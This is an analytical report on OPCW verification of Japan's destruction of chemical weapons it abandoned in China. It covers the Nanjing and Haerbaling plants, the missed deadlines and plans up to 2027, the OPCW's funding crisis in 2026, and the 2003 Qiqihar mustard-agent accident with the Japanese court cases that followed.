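Years before the Nanjing plant, inspectors had trouble examining shells because recovery teams sealed them for storage before the governments declared them. Inspectors who visited declared storehouses found closed packages. By April 2003 the Secretariat had carried out eight initial inspections of these stores. It asked to see shells before they were sealed, and Japan and China accepted three more inspections during excavations, before they had declared the shells found there. A shell's condition also helps determine whether it counts as old, and so who pays for some of the inspections.

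Japan presented these early visits as proof of openness. In the same statement, it argued that the OPCW could streamline verification as long as the work stayed transparent, because shells in such poor condition were very unlikely to be used as weapons.

The OPCW's *Agreed Detailed Plan for Verification of the Destruction*, which the Executive Council approved on 29 June 2010, sets up a fairly light inspection regime. The two states notify the Secretariat of each deployment, preferably at least 90 days ahead, and three or four inspectors come with about 200 kilograms of equipment. The plan calls for at least one inspection at each deployment. The Secretariat, China and Japan decide the frequency and length of inspections by consensus, so either government can resist more frequent inspections.

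Inspectors have unimpeded access to the plant and, where relevant, its storage area, subject to safety rules. They can watch on camera from the control room as each shell arrives, is prepared and is destroyed. They can fix seals and tags to shells and equipment, as agreed with the two governments, and check that nobody has disturbed them. They also compare what they see with transport and destruction records, scans of the shells, photographs from before and after, air measurements and analyses of the waste. At the end they confirm that the metal casings are damaged beyond use.

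Much of this evidence comes from the two states that the inspectors are checking. Plant staff control the cameras. China and Japan keep the inventory and, where the plant's procedures call for sampling, take and analyse the samples, while inspectors watch or review the results. If the Secretariat sends nobody for part of an operation, it relies on video recordings and documents that the two governments supply. The two states' opposed interests reduce the risk of false evidence. Japan benefits from a high count of destroyed shells, but China wants the land cleared and has good reason to object to a false count. The arrangement would be much weaker if both states wanted to hide the same thing.

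Once the plant has finished at a site, the Secretariat gives both governments a report of the number and type of all the weapons destroyed there within 30 days. The plan does not give the inspectors the power to halt the work themselves. They can raise anomalies, ask for explanations and report. Any change to the checks needs the consent of both states and the Council's approval.

### Nanjing's results and the plants that followed

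The Nanjing plant destroyed 35,681 items between October 2010 and June 2012, about three-quarters of all those declared at that point. Some shells were brought from neighbouring storehouses. Japan called the operation a great success but reported customs difficulties with the equipment, cracks in the detonation chamber, incomplete detonation of some shells, and suspected dioxin. Its account should be read with caution because Japan wrote this paper to defend its record after missing the 2012 deadline. But two of the faults were in equipment that Japan had supplied, and a government that only wanted to blame its partner would have left them out.

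Destroying more than 35,000 items in twenty months was quick, especially with five months lost. Preparations had taken longer, since the two governments chose the site in 2008. Nanjing was also an easy case in one respect, because the teams had already dug up, identified and stored the weapons.

The later sites were slower to start and had far fewer weapons. Under the destruction plan that the Council adopted in February 2012, work at Wuhan and Shijiazhuang was expected to begin and end that year. Work at Shijiazhuang began only in December, shortly before the winter break. Work at Wuhan had to wait for the Nanjing plant, which was still in Nanjing in early 2013 because Japan was treating contaminated waste there. The Convention does not require the destruction of such waste, but Japan had taken on the task after consulting China, and technical faults delayed the work.

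| Site | Destruction began | Items destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| Nanjing | October 2010 | 35,681 by June 2012, when the work ended |
| Shijiazhuang | December 2012 | 250 before the first winter break, with about 1,450 planned |
| Harbin | May 2019 | 6,970 by the end of August 2024 |
| Wuhan, with a newer and more mobile plant | May 2024 | 3,278 from June to August 2024 |

By the end of August 2024 the mobile plants had destroyed 48,925 items. Nanjing accounts for 73 percent of these, and the plants destroyed the rest over the following twelve years. The pandemic explains part of the slowdown, since the Harbin plant was idle in 2020 and 2021. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs had earlier acknowledged some progress from joint efforts but complained that the overall rate of destruction had fallen far behind.

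The plants have also become less mobile than Abe's announcement suggested. Under the 2012 plan, the southern plant was to move from Wuhan to Guangzhou, but the weapons stored in Guangzhou and Jiujiang went to Wuhan instead. Stores from Jincheng and Bayannaoer went to Taiyuan, to await destruction at Xinzhou or another site once the work in Wuhan was over. Using fewer sites reduces the number of designs to negotiate and places to inspect, but it requires more journeys with decayed shells, and China is responsible for transport.

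### When the inspectorate ran short of money

The OPCW's inspectors depend on money from governments outside the dispute between Japan and China. On 23 November 2026 the Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, told the annual conference in The Hague that member states still owed about €20 million for the year, roughly a quarter of the budget. She had asked all divisions to pause operational activities from 1 December and review their plans for 2027, according to TASS's *OPCW to partially suspend operations starting December 1* (2026). Kommersant's *Глава ОЗХО предупредила о риске прекращения операций в организации с 1 января* (2026) reported that planned operations would have to stop from 1 January unless the arrears arrived very soon.

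Most of the shortfall appears to come from the United States. Greg Koblentz, an American weapons expert, said that by October it had paid only 20 percent of its €17 million contribution, according to The Times of Israel's *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026). If it paid nothing more before the conference, the unpaid remainder made up about two-thirds of the gap. The State Department declined to comment on specific contributions but said it valued the OPCW's mission and the efficient use of its budget, according to Head Topics' *OPCW事務局長が財政危機を表明 米国拠出金未納が主因* (2026), a Japanese news item.

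The OPCW's reserve stood at €8.1 million in mid-2024, enough for less than two months of operations, according to its *Statement at the 56th Session of the Advisory Body* (2024). Dallafior said in November 2026 that the reserve was exhausted. Germany and Spain gave extra money that month, but it was for specific trust funds and could not cover the shortfall in the general budget, according to the Egyptian news site Sada Elbalad's *منظمة حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية قد تعلق أنشطتها في يناير 2027* (2026).

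The activities Dallafior named included training and deployments to Syria. It is unclear whether the pause would also affect the inspections in China. Japan pays for most verification of its abandoned weapons, which should protect those inspections to some extent, but its money covers particular visits rather than the organisation that recruits the inspectors, pays their salaries and keeps the records.

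The pandemic gives some idea of what would happen without inspectors. On-site inspections stopped until the end of 2022, but destruction resumed at Haerbaling, the largest burial site, in May 2021 and at Harbin in 2022. Destruction can therefore continue without inspectors present, because Japan's money and China's labour do not go through the OPCW. For mobile plants, the 2010 plan lets the OPCW's Secretariat check recordings and documents later. A backlog of these checks is tolerable for a few months, but clearing it also takes staff.

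A pause would affect new sites sooner. Under the 2010 plan, the Secretariat visits each new site to learn about the site and the technology and to judge whether the planned checks are adequate. It first visited Shijiazhuang in early December 2012, and destruction began there the same month. A long pause could therefore delay the next plant even if Japan and China were ready. The timing lessens the effect, because harsh winter weather already halts much of the work in northern China. But a pause that lasted into spring would cut into the working season of 2027, when the current plan expires.

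An inspectorate for data centres that was funded by annual contributions would be exposed in the same way. A large contributor could weaken the checks on every site by paying late, including sites in which it had no stake. Neither the home state nor the host state could prevent this, and either might welcome the gap in inspections. If the two states funded the inspectors directly, the visits would be less vulnerable to other contributors' late payments, but the inspectors would depend on the states they were checking.

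In China the inspectors are also the Council's main independent source on a dispute it otherwise hears about from the two governments. OPCW (2026) records that China and Japan had filed separate papers on the progress of the work for the Council's March session, where each delegation gave a briefing, Japan made a statement, and China used its right of reply. By November the OPCW was struggling to pay for its existing monitoring, let alone the stronger monitoring China had requested in March.

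## Haerbaling: the largest burial site and five deadlines

Most of the chemical weapons that Japan still has to destroy in China lie in two pits at Haerbaling, in the north-eastern province of Jilin. Digging there began only in November 2012, after the first two of the programme's five deadlines had passed.

China, not the Japanese army, buried the weapons at Haerbaling. OPCW's *Report of the Chairperson of the Executive Council* (2015) describes what Chinese officials told a visiting delegation from the Council. They said China had tried to destroy the weapons after the war but lacked the expertise and money to finish, so it moved them to remote areas. Japan is still responsible, because the Convention makes the state that left the weapons in China responsible for them, even if they were later moved within the country. But because the weapons were buried after the war, Japan's wartime records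 cannot show what is in the pits.

### How many weapons there are

In 1992 China's delegate in Geneva spoke of about 2.3 million munitions. The totals usually quoted from the 1990s are China's estimate of about 2 million and Japan's of about 700,000. By 2015 Japan estimated that 300,000 to 400,000 weapons lay at Haerbaling. A Chinese official put the number there at about 330,000, which OPCW (2017) also used.

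Part of the drop occurs because the older totals covered the whole country and the newer ones cover a single site. In 2015 Japan knew of about 53,000 weapons outside Haerbaling, for a total of 350,000 to 450,000. If the Chinese total of 2 million is right, more than a million weapons are still undiscovered, after subtracting the 300,000 that China said in 1992 it had destroyed or partly treated. Japan's representative told the 2015 delegation that almost all the documents had been lost, so nobody knew how many weapons the army had left in China.

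### The trial plants and the large chambers

The two governments chose the site for the Haerbaling plant in 2003. China wrote 78 environmental standards for the work and began applying them at the end of 2004. The plant destroyed its first shells ten years later, in December 2014.

Each pit has a building over it. Workers clear away the soil, lift out the shells and X-ray them, then pack the chemical ones for storage or destruction. Nearly all the items in the pits are chemical weapons. Of 1,050 X-rayed in spring 2015, only nine were something else. At a scrap dealer's yard in Dunhua, by contrast, teams dug up about 31,100 items to find 1,496 chemical weapons.

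Japan began with two trial chambers, which used the same methods as the mobile plants. For one common type of 90-millimetre shell, the heated chamber could destroy 36 a day in 2015 and the explosive one 12. Crews worked one shift, Monday to Friday, and only from April to November because winter temperatures fall to minus 30 degrees. At that rate the plant would destroy about 8,400 shells a year and need 36 to 48 years to empty the pits. Digging was no faster, at around 40 weapons a day.

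Members of the delegation pointed out that the work would finish far behind schedule. The Japanese side replied that the plant was still in its test period and that it was discussing more staff, longer hours and more electricity with China. The site did not have enough power to dig up and destroy weapons at the same time. The two governments also disagreed on how many weapons the storehouses could hold. Japan said 75,000 and China said 36,000.

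The big increase in capacity came seven years later. Japan installed large new chambers in 2021 and started them in October 2022, according to its paper for the 2023 review conference of the Convention. Each has 12 times the capacity of the earlier explosive chamber. By the end of March 2023, Haerbaling had destroyed 23,800 weapons in more than eight years. By the end of August 2024, the total was 56,480, according to a later Japanese report. In the last three months of that period, the site destroyed 8,894 weapons, or about 137 each weekday, nearly three times the trial chambers' capacity.

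### The deadlines of 2007 and 2012

The Convention's original ten-year deadline was 29 April 2007, three and a half years before the first plant, at Nanjing, began work. China and Japan jointly asked for more time, and on 5 July 2006 the Executive Council extended the deadline to 29 April 2012 under the paragraph that allows changes in "exceptional circumstances". Asada (2014), a lawyer who took part in the final stage of the treaty negotiations, describes this history in *The OPCW's Arrangements for Missed Destruction Deadlines Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*.

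Japan was not legally late in April 2007, because China had joined in asking for the extension and the Council had granted it. China nevertheless counts 2007 as the first of four failures and describes the next five years as a grace period.

The failure of 2012 is much clearer. The new deadline was also the Convention's final 15-year limit for destroying ordinary stockpiles. With a few months left, only the Nanjing plant was working and nobody had started digging at Haerbaling. During 2011 the Council encouraged the two governments to agree on a plan for the remaining weapons and asked them to report it. On 15 February 2012 it adopted decision EC-67/DEC.6, with their joint plan attached. The decision is also the basis for Japan's regular progress reports and for Council delegations' visits to the sites. On 1 May Director-General Ahmet Üzümcü told the Council that the deadline "has not been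 fully met".

### The deadlines of 2016 and 2022

The 2012 plan scheduled the work to run until the end of 2016. By the end of May 2015, Japan had destroyed 37,956 of 52,573 declared weapons, most of them at Nanjing and only 249 at Haerbaling. China's vice foreign minister told the visiting delegation that the work was again falling noticeably behind. Japanese officials stressed how corroded the weapons were, how often new ones turned up, and how much Chinese laws and procedures differed from Japan's.

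China and Japan jointly submitted the next plan on 2 March 2017, two months after the old one had run out, and the Council adopted it a week later. The text, which Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published in Japanese, is full of qualifications. For declared weapons outside Haerbaling, Japan would make its best efforts towards the goal of finishing in 2022 as far as possible. For Haerbaling, it would also make its best efforts to finish in 2022 and would draw up a detailed plan, if possible within 2017, that allowed for uncertainty about how many weapons were buried there. The two governments could also consider moving the target dates if newly declared weapons were destroyed before older ones.

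By the end of March 2023, Japan had destroyed 65,894 of 98,293 declared weapons. At Haerbaling, it had destroyed less than a tenth of the weapons thought to be buried there, even by the lowest estimate. The pandemic had stopped work at the site from early 2020 until May 2021.

This time the governments had agreed on a new plan before the old one ran out. On 15 September 2022 the Director-General and envoys from several countries toured the programme by video link, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2022), and on 4 October the Council adopted the plan. The Council attached both the 2017 and 2022 plans to the 2012 decision as further annexes, amending the decision each time to match. The 2012 decision, which was about a missed deadline, therefore still governs the programme, with new dates added.

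China has agreed to each of these changes, as the Convention requires, but has still blamed Japan each time a date has passed. These positions are compatible, since agreeing to a new date doesn't mean accepting the reasons for missing the old one. But it is harder for China to argue that Japan missed a realistic date only through neglect when Chinese officials helped choose the date and knew the state of the site.

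### Late without a finding of breach

The Convention has a formal procedure for states that break it. If a state ignores the Council's request to correct a problem, the conference of all members can restrict the state's rights, recommend collective measures or, in the most serious cases, refer the matter to the United Nations. Asada argues that when members missed their deadlines, the OPCW avoided this procedure and created an informal one instead.

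His main case is about the ordinary stockpiles. By 2011 it was clear that the United States, Russia and Libya would not finish by April 2012, and the Convention allowed no further extension. The Council did not think the formal measures were workable. In December 2011 the conference instead used its general power to consider any matter within the scope of the Convention. It let the three states continue under plans with their own completion dates, while they kept paying for destruction and verification. The dates were December 2015 for Russia, December 2016 for Libya and September 2023 for the United States.

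Asada compares this with the non-compliance procedures of environmental treaties, such as the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer. A state that cannot meet its obligations may report itself, and the other members try to bring it back into compliance without accusing it of wrongdoing. The American case is similar because the United States had warned in 2006 that it did not expect to meet the 2012 date. Iran objected at the time, calling the American delay a clear case of non-compliance. It wanted the decision to include that finding, report the matter to the United Nations and set a short limit for the remaining stocks.

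Asada finds that the Director-General treated Japan's abandoned weapons in much the same way as the stockpiles. He distinguishes the Council's two decisions on the abandoned weapons. In 2006 the Council changed the treaty's time limit at the request of both governments. In 2012 it endorsed an agreement between them that it had encouraged, which he thinks is closer to the paragraph that lets a bilateral agreement take precedence over the annex. On this reading, Japan's dates since 2012 come from a plan that the Council supervises, and a missed date leads to talks about the next plan. The plans of 2017 and 2022, which came after his article, fit that description.

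The informal procedure has a good record with the stockpiles. The OPCW verified in 2023 that members had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared (OPCW 2024). A public accusation would probably not have made the American or Russian plants work faster. But those states knew what they had and where it was, so extensions gave them time to finish a defined job. Japan has missed two more deadlines since 2012, and the procedure has no penalty for that beyond criticism at the next meeting.

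Japan might also try to justify its lateness by pointing to safety, which the Convention says must have the highest priority when states destroy chemical weapons. Asada considers this argument in the case of the United States and thinks it unclear whether the safety rule could override the time limit. Japan often mentions safety when it explains delays. But it has promised several times to put safety first and still finish by a set date, so it would have to explain what it had learned since making those promises.

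### What Japan promised for 2027

The OPCW's *Destruction Plan Beyond the Year 2022 for the Chemical Weapons* (2022) is more definite than the 2017 plan about some weapons but gives no date for others.

| Weapons | Japan's undertaking | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Declared by the end of 2022 and stored away from Haerbaling | "Plans to complete" destruction | End of 2027 |
| Buried or stored at Haerbaling, or in storehouses around it | "Plans to complete" destruction | End of 2027 |
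| Possible chemical weapons in temporary storage that China had reported by the end of 2022 | "Best efforts" to identify them by the end of 2023; "plans to complete" destruction | End of 2025 |
| Suspected at Mudanjiang, Yichun and Dunhua | "Best efforts, in good faith" to finish digging | End of 2025 |
| Liaoyuan | Start destruction in early 2026 and finish as early as possible | No end date |
| Jiamusi, Shangzhi and Hunchun | Agree on an excavation plan by the end of 2023, then "best efforts" to carry it out | No end date |
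| Confirmed later | "Faithfully implement" the duties in the Convention | No date |

"Plans to complete" is a statement of intention rather than a guarantee, but it is firmer than the 2017 promise to make best efforts towards a goal as far as possible. The wording makes sense for weapons in storehouses, because Japan knows how many there are. Haerbaling has the same wording and date, although nobody knows how many weapons are in the pits. The 2022 plan drops the 2017 plan's allowance for that uncertainty.

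The wording is weaker where Japan has less control. Finishing an excavation depends on what is in the ground and on Chinese permits, so Japan promises only to make an effort to finish. This is reasonable, but it makes a broken promise hard to prove. The excavation plan for Jiamusi, Shangzhi and Hunchun was nine months late in September 2024, and Global Times reported in September 2026 that digging at those places and at Mudanjiang was still unfinished. China can show that the date for Mudanjiang has passed, but to show that Japan broke its promise, it would also have to show that Japan did not try hard enough.

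The plan also lets the two governments discuss adjustments to any part as the work progresses, taking account of safety, the environment and technical matters. They may submit a revised plan to the Council in two cases. The first is when teams destroy newly declared weapons before older ones, which allows them to deal first with a dangerous find near a town but means that each new discovery can delay the older weapons. The second is when the pandemic or "other reasons that cannot be attributed to either side" cancel or postpone the work.

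The second case works well for events such as a pandemic or a flood, but much less well for the delays that Japan and China argue about. They could rely on it only if they agreed that neither was at fault, and China has blamed Japan for years. If Japan pointed to corroded shells, China could answer that Japan had cut its budget. Neither government has a right to an adjustment, since under the plan they only "may" consider one. Japan would therefore have to rely on the broader clause about progress, which does not mention fault, or negotiate a new plan.

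### What the totals measure

Japan reports running totals of the weapons it has declared to the OPCW and the weapons it has destroyed. Minami (2025), Japan's ambassador to the OPCW at the time, and his successor Michii gave the latest totals to the Executive Council. The fourth column shows the difference between the two totals.

| Date | Declared | Destroyed | Declared but not destroyed | Source |
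|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 May 2015 | 52,573 | 37,956 | 14,617 | OPCW |
| Early April 2023 | 98,293 | 65,894 | 32,399 | Japan |
| 31 August 2024 | 127,425 | 105,405 | 22,020 | Japan |
| 31 August 2025 | 163,714 | about 133,659 | about 30,055 | Minami |
| End of February 2026 | 183,133 | 149,378 | 33,755 | Michii |

The share of declared weapons destroyed rose from 72 percent in 2015 to 82 percent in February 2026. This share excludes almost everything still in the pits, because Japan declares a weapon only after someone has dug it up. If Japan stopped digging and destroyed only the weapons already in its storehouses, the share would rise to 100 percent with most of Haerbaling untouched.

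The 2023 figures allow a better estimate because Japan gave separate totals for Haerbaling and everywhere else. It had declared 60,025 weapons from other places. Adding the 300,000 to 400,000 estimated at Haerbaling gives 360,000 to 460,000. Japan had destroyed 14 to 18 percent of those, compared with 67 percent of the declared weapons. On the same basis, the 149,378 destroyed by February 2026 come to 32 to 41 percent. The true share is lower, because teams have found more weapons outside Haerbaling since 2023 and nobody can count those still hidden.

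According to the Russian news site Life.ru's *«Всё в земле»* (2026), Russia's ambassador to the OPCW, Vladimir Tarabrin, told the news agency TASS that specialists manage to destroy only a few hundred shells a year, that the 2027 plan will obviously fail and that the work will take decades. The first claim is wrong. Japan destroyed about 28,000 weapons in the year to August 2025, in operations that OPCW inspectors check, and the Harbin plant alone destroyed 1,172 in three months in the summer of 2024. A few hundred a year would fit the start of the trials at Haerbaling in 2014 and 2015. Tarabrin was also not a neutral observer, since Japan had pressed Russia at the Council in March 2026 to explain reports of riot control agents on the front lines in Ukraine.

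His prediction about 2027 is much better founded. Even if every weapon destroyed between August 2024 and February 2026 came from Haerbaling, which overstates the site's output, about 100,000 of its weapons would be gone and at least 200,000 would remain on the lowest estimate. Work is possible from April to November, so Japan would have 16 months before the end of 2027 and would need to destroy about 12,500 weapons a month. Japan destroyed about 3,000 a month there in the summer of 2024. It could meet the date only if the pits held far fewer weapons than both governments believe.

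At the pace of the year to August 2025, when plants across China were running, destroying another 200,000 to 300,000 weapons at Haerbaling would take about seven to eleven years, so the work there should not take decades unless it slows down. No such estimate is possible for the rest of the country because the number of weapons is unknown.

### What Japan has spent

Japan told the 2015 delegation that it had invested almost €1.26 billion, about 30 percent of it at Haerbaling. The total had reached about €3.1 billion by the end of the 2021 financial year, in March 2022, according to Japan's paper for the 2023 review conference. The yearly budget was about €224 million in 2015, roughly twice the 2009 figure, and reached a record €488 million in 2022. Japan budgets in yen, so exchange rates affect comparisons in euros, but they can't explain an increase this large.

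By April 2023 Japan had spent at least €47,000 for each weapon destroyed. That figure includes chambers, roads and storehouses that will also be used for later weapons, so the average should fall as work continues. It still gives some idea of how much a state may have to spend if it agrees to provide "all necessary" resources to clear another country's land without knowing how much there is to clear.

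Spending is not a reliable measure of work done. In 2008 Tokyo prosecutors pursued former executives of Pacific Consultants International, a Japanese engineering consultancy, for overcharging the government on the chemical weapons project. Japan's 2023 paper cites its total spending as evidence of commitment and does not mention the case. China had an interest too, since money lost to a contractor did not help clear its land, but the billing was between a Japanese firm and a Japanese ministry. The Convention obliges Japan to provide resources but gives China no right to audit how Japan spends them.

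Spending has fallen more recently. Japan's November 2025 progress report recorded a 6.8 percent drop that year, according to Xinhua's *China urges Japan to speed up disposal of abandoned chemical weapons* (2025), before the 22 percent cut that China reported for 2026. One figure refers to expenditure and the other to the budget, so they may not measure the same thing. If they do, spending in 2026 would be about 27 percent lower than in 2024.

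A smaller budget does not have to mean less work, since Japan had already bought the large chambers at Haerbaling and had them running. The 2025 budget cut did not noticeably slow destruction. Japan destroyed weapons at a rate of about 27,900 a year between April 2023 and August 2024, and destroyed 28,254 in the following year. The larger cut in 2026 is harder to defend, because the stock of declared weapons awaiting destruction had grown by more than 11,000 in the 18 months to February 2026, and meeting the 2027 deadline required a much faster pace.

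### Why the work is late

Japan's first explanation for the delays is the condition of the weapons, which are corroded and still dangerous to handle, as the injuries of May 2026 showed. Yet the weapons were in no better condition when Japan destroyed roughly as many in the year to August 2025 as in the eight years before April 2023. Larger chambers and twice as many Japanese staff accounted for much of the increase. Corrosion makes each shell slow and expensive to deal with, but a programme with more equipment and staff can still destroy more shells a year.

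Winter stops outdoor work in northern China for about four months a year, but both governments knew this when they chose each deadline. The pandemic was unforeseen and set Haerbaling back more than a year, but it cannot explain most of the shortfall at the end of 2022, when the site was more than 275,000 weapons short of even the lowest estimate.

Missing archives explain delays elsewhere in China better than those at Haerbaling, where the locations of the pits are known. In 2015 a Chinese representative said that Japan had not provided any information on where the weapons were or how many there were. Japan says it handed over wartime records and former soldiers' testimony between 1993 and 2007. That material may have been too general to direct a digging team, which would explain the disagreement. Better maps would reduce the danger to builders and farmers, but they would have done little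 to speed up destruction since 2024, because teams have been declaring weapons faster than the plants can destroy them.

At Haerbaling, China's charge that Japan made too little effort therefore fits the trial years best. Japan ran small chambers on one shift, five days a week, a pace at which clearing the site would have taken decades. The large chambers started almost eight years after the first tests. Japan's budget doubled between 2009 and 2015, but the resources were still far below what the job required.

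Japan did not control all of that. In 2015 it needed China's agreement for extra shifts and more staff, and China was responsible for building the site's infrastructure, including its electricity supply. A single government controlling both the money and the site could have settled these questions alone. It might also have spent less, since much of the pressure on Japan to increase its budget has come from China. The division of duties probably slowed decisions about the site, but it also gave the programme a critic, China, with a strong interest in seeing it finished.

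### The visit and the conference of 2026

Council delegations have visited every two or three years since 2013, with one visit held by video link, and have generally praised both governments in their reports. In 2017 the Council's chair noted good cooperation. In 2024 then Director-General Fernando Arias commended the progress and said that the OPCW had carried out 168 inspections of abandoned weapons in China.

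The visit that began on 31 August 2026 included stops in Hunchun, Dunhua and Haerbaling. Dallafior went with the Council's chair and diplomats from 12 countries, according to *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on September 7, 2026* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). Mao said that the delegation supported the OPCW in urging Japan to destroy the weapons without further delay. This is the host government's account of its guests' views, and its wording is sharper than that of the earlier reports by the Council and the OPCW. Global Times used the visit to attack Japan's talk of its "huge sacrifices", and reported that some people in Japan claim the army handed the weapons over to China and so never abandoned them.

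At the annual conference in The Hague in November, Shen Bo, a Chinese diplomat at the OPCW, asked for more staff, technology and money, better information on burial sites and faster digging. He also said Japan should take responsibility for polluted soil and water, for which the 2022 plan sets no cleanup date. Tarabrin supported China and said the work was Japan's obligation, not charity. Dallafior called the work "a difficult task, but one that must be accomplished", according to Xinhua.

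The Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun was blunter, saying on 26 November that the slow progress was fundamentally due to Tokyo's distorted view of history, along with its neglect of the danger and insufficient resources, according to *China Urges Japan to Speed Up Removal of WWII-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. This explanation is hard to test. Japanese budgets rose for more than a decade and then fell, and the figures do not show that views about the war caused either change.

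The same day, defence ministry spokesperson Chen Xi criticised right-wing groups in Japan for claiming that the weapons had become harmless and that legal liability for them had expired, according to Xinhua's *China urges Japan to accelerate disposal of abandoned chemical weapons* (2026). Both claims are wrong, because leaking shells still injure people and the Convention puts no time limit on the duty to destroy them. In its reports to the Council, Japan's government has used neither argument and continues to accept the duty.

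The 2022 plan expires at the end of 2027, and the two governments will probably submit another joint plan, as they did in 2017 and 2022. Before anyone knows how many weapons are in the pits, the governments will have to decide whether to give Haerbaling another fixed date.

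## Qiqihar: accidents, victims and polluted ground

The Convention obliges Japan to destroy the weapons it left, but it does not specify who must compensate people injured by shells that have not yet been removed, or who must clean the ground around leaking shells. Both questions came up in August 2003 at Qiqihar, a city in Heilongjiang province. The two governments negotiated a settlement over the accident within eleven weeks. Many of the victims later sued in Japan and lost, and who must clean the polluted soil is still unresolved.

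### Five drums under a car park

At about four in the morning on 4 August 2003, workers digging a car park for a new housing estate unearthed five metal drums of mustard agent, an oily liquid that blisters the skin and damages the eyes and lungs. The site had been an ammunition depot, first for the Japanese army's Unit 516 and later for the Chinese army, according to the legal scholar Kunihiko Yoshida, who interviewed victims in 2016 for *中国での毒ガス兵器遺棄を巡る戦後補償問題（１）* (2017). Both governments therefore had reason to suspect that munitions were buried there. Residents told him that shells had also turned up during the estate's construction.

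The workers did not know what the drums held and sold them for scrap. Li Guizhen, who bought them, scooped out the liquid at a recycling yard and died in hospital on 21 August. Trucks carried soil from the site to several parts of the city. By about seven on the first morning, a ten-year-old was playing in some of this soil in a school yard. The child soon had blisters on both legs, which turned black.

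Residents called the police at eight that evening, and the city sent a large force to stop the pollution spreading, according to China Daily (2003). The force did not find all the contaminated soil. Yang Shumao had bought some for his garden, six kilometres from the site. It was delivered on 11 August, a week after the alarm, and he was poisoned that evening while levelling it. A woman in the same village fell ill in the same way on 17 August. Although Japan had left the drums, only the Chinese authorities could trace the trucks that had carried the soil away.

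Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs counts 44 injured, including the man who died. Other reports differ by one or two.

### From protest to payment

China's foreign ministry protested to the Japanese embassy on 8 August, shortly before Japan's chief cabinet secretary, Yasuo Fukuda, was due to attend a reception in Beijing for the 25th anniversary of the two countries' peace treaty. Hidehisa Horinouchi, who took part in the talks as head of the China Division of Japan's foreign ministry, describes what followed in *The Remnants of War* (2023), a chapter first published in 2006. On 10 August Premier Wen Jiabao asked Fukuda for appropriate measures. Fukuda replied that Japanese experts were investigating and that Japan would act once the facts were clear.

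Two days later Wang Yi, who had signed the 1999 memorandum for China and was now a vice foreign minister, called in Japan's ambassador to protest again. During August Japan sent investigators, a team to seal the drums temporarily and a group of doctors. In November it packed the drums properly. This raised no legal difficulty, because the drums were abandoned chemical weapons, which Japan had to deal with.

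The memorandum has a clause on accidents, which FAS reproduces from Japan's announcement. If an accident occurs "during the destruction operation", the two governments must consult immediately. Japan must then take measures satisfactory to both sides "to provide necessary compensation", and China must cooperate. The clause doesn't make compensation depend on fault, which favours anyone hurt. But it sets no amounts or deadlines, and it gives rights to the governments rather than to the victims.

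The clause also did not cover Qiqihar. The memorandum uses the same term, "destruction operation", for the work that China consents to Japan doing on Chinese territory, which does not include a Chinese builder digging a car park. China might have argued that the operation includes every weapon Japan must eventually destroy, but then the word "during" would have little meaning. The clause therefore covers people near a planned excavation, where trained staff are present, but not people who find a drum by chance.

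The governments filled the gap with a procedure close to the clause's. They held three rounds of talks, which also covered how to prevent similar accidents and improve the whole programme. On 19 October they confirmed in writing that Japan would pay 300 million yen, about $2.7 million, and that this was a final settlement of the accident's aftermath. The next day, at a summit in Bangkok, President Hu Jintao told Prime Minister Junichiro Koizumi that officials had reached agreement.

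Japan and China did not agree on what to call the money. Japan's account describes it as costs of the project for disposing of abandoned chemical weapons. China's spokeswoman, Zhang Qiyue, called it compensation and added that no sum could make up for the harm, according to Xinhua's *Japan to pay China 300m yen for Qiqihar incident* (2003). In early September, Cabinet sources had told the Yomiuri newspaper that the Japanese government planned to pay "sympathy money" to the dead man's family and cover the others' medical costs, according to Radio Free Asia's *Japan Will Compensate Chinese Gas Victims* (2003). In Japan such a payment expresses concern without admitting fault.

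Japan described the money as spending under a duty it already accepted, so it did not concede that it owed the injured people anything. That probably mattered a lot in October 2003, because a Tokyo court had just ordered the government to pay other Chinese victims and the government was contesting the order. China could tell its public that Japan had compensated the victims. Each side tolerated the other's description, and the money arrived far sooner than a court could have awarded it.

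The label also fitted a payment that went to China rather than to the victims, and which Chinese authorities then distributed. Yang told Yoshida that most victims received about 170,000 yuan in hand, with a further 100,000 yuan or more for medical bills, and that the dead man's family received one million yuan. One woman who received 330,000 yuan towards her hospital bills later struggled to pay for further treatment, according to an article on the OPCW website.

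The settlement was final, but victims were still ill. In August 2005, less than two years after the payment, six victims, three of them children, took a list of requests for help to Tokyo, The Japan Times reported in *Victims of poison gas ask for help*. A senior vice foreign minister said he would see what he could do. By the time Yoshida met him in 2016, Yang had borrowed money for medicine and had thought of suicide. The child from the school yard, by then 23, had moved house and changed names because of discrimination, and could not hold an ordinary job. These were among the milder cases. *Ghosts From the Shells*, in the Chinese online magazine Sixth Tone, describes survivors with failing eyesight and, later, cancer.

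Yoshida thinks Japan should do more, but he also asks why the Chinese government has not done more. He points out that Japan helps survivors of the American atomic bombs, including those living in South Korea, although it did not drop them. China could likewise help victims of the abandoned weapons without giving up its claim that Japan is responsible.

### The victims in Japanese courts

Chinese victims of the weapons sued under Japan's State Redress Act, which makes the state liable for harm that its officials unlawfully cause. Most Chinese claims over the war had failed, either because China had renounced war reparations in the 1972 joint communiqué that restored relations with Japan or because a 20-year time limit had run out, according to JURIST's *Japan court nixes damages for WWII-era chemical weapons leak* (2007). The victims argue that China's government renounced its own claims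 and had no power to give up those of individuals, according to *Legal Actions and Responses* by Canada ALPHA, a group that campaigns for them.

In the weapons cases, lawyers could avoid both obstacles. They could argue that Japan had acted unlawfully after the war by failing to look for the weapons or warn anyone about them. A government can hardly have renounced claims in 1972 over a failure that continued into the 1990s. The reported rulings therefore depend mostly on whether Japan had a duty to prevent the harm and could have done so.

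In 2003 the Tokyo District Court reached opposite decisions, within five months, on whether Japan had to compensate victims of the abandoned weapons. On 15 May it ruled that the Japanese army had dumped the weapons illegally but refused the 80 million yen that five victims sought, according to Asahi Shimbun (2003). The court held that Japan had no duty to collect the weapons because its sovereignty did not extend to China after 1945. In late September the court ordered the government to pay 190 million yen to 13 victims or their families. The presiding judge criticised the government for failing to investigate the weapons and inform China about them even after the two countries resumed relations, according to Japan Press Weekly's *Court orders government to pay for damages from poison gas weapons*.

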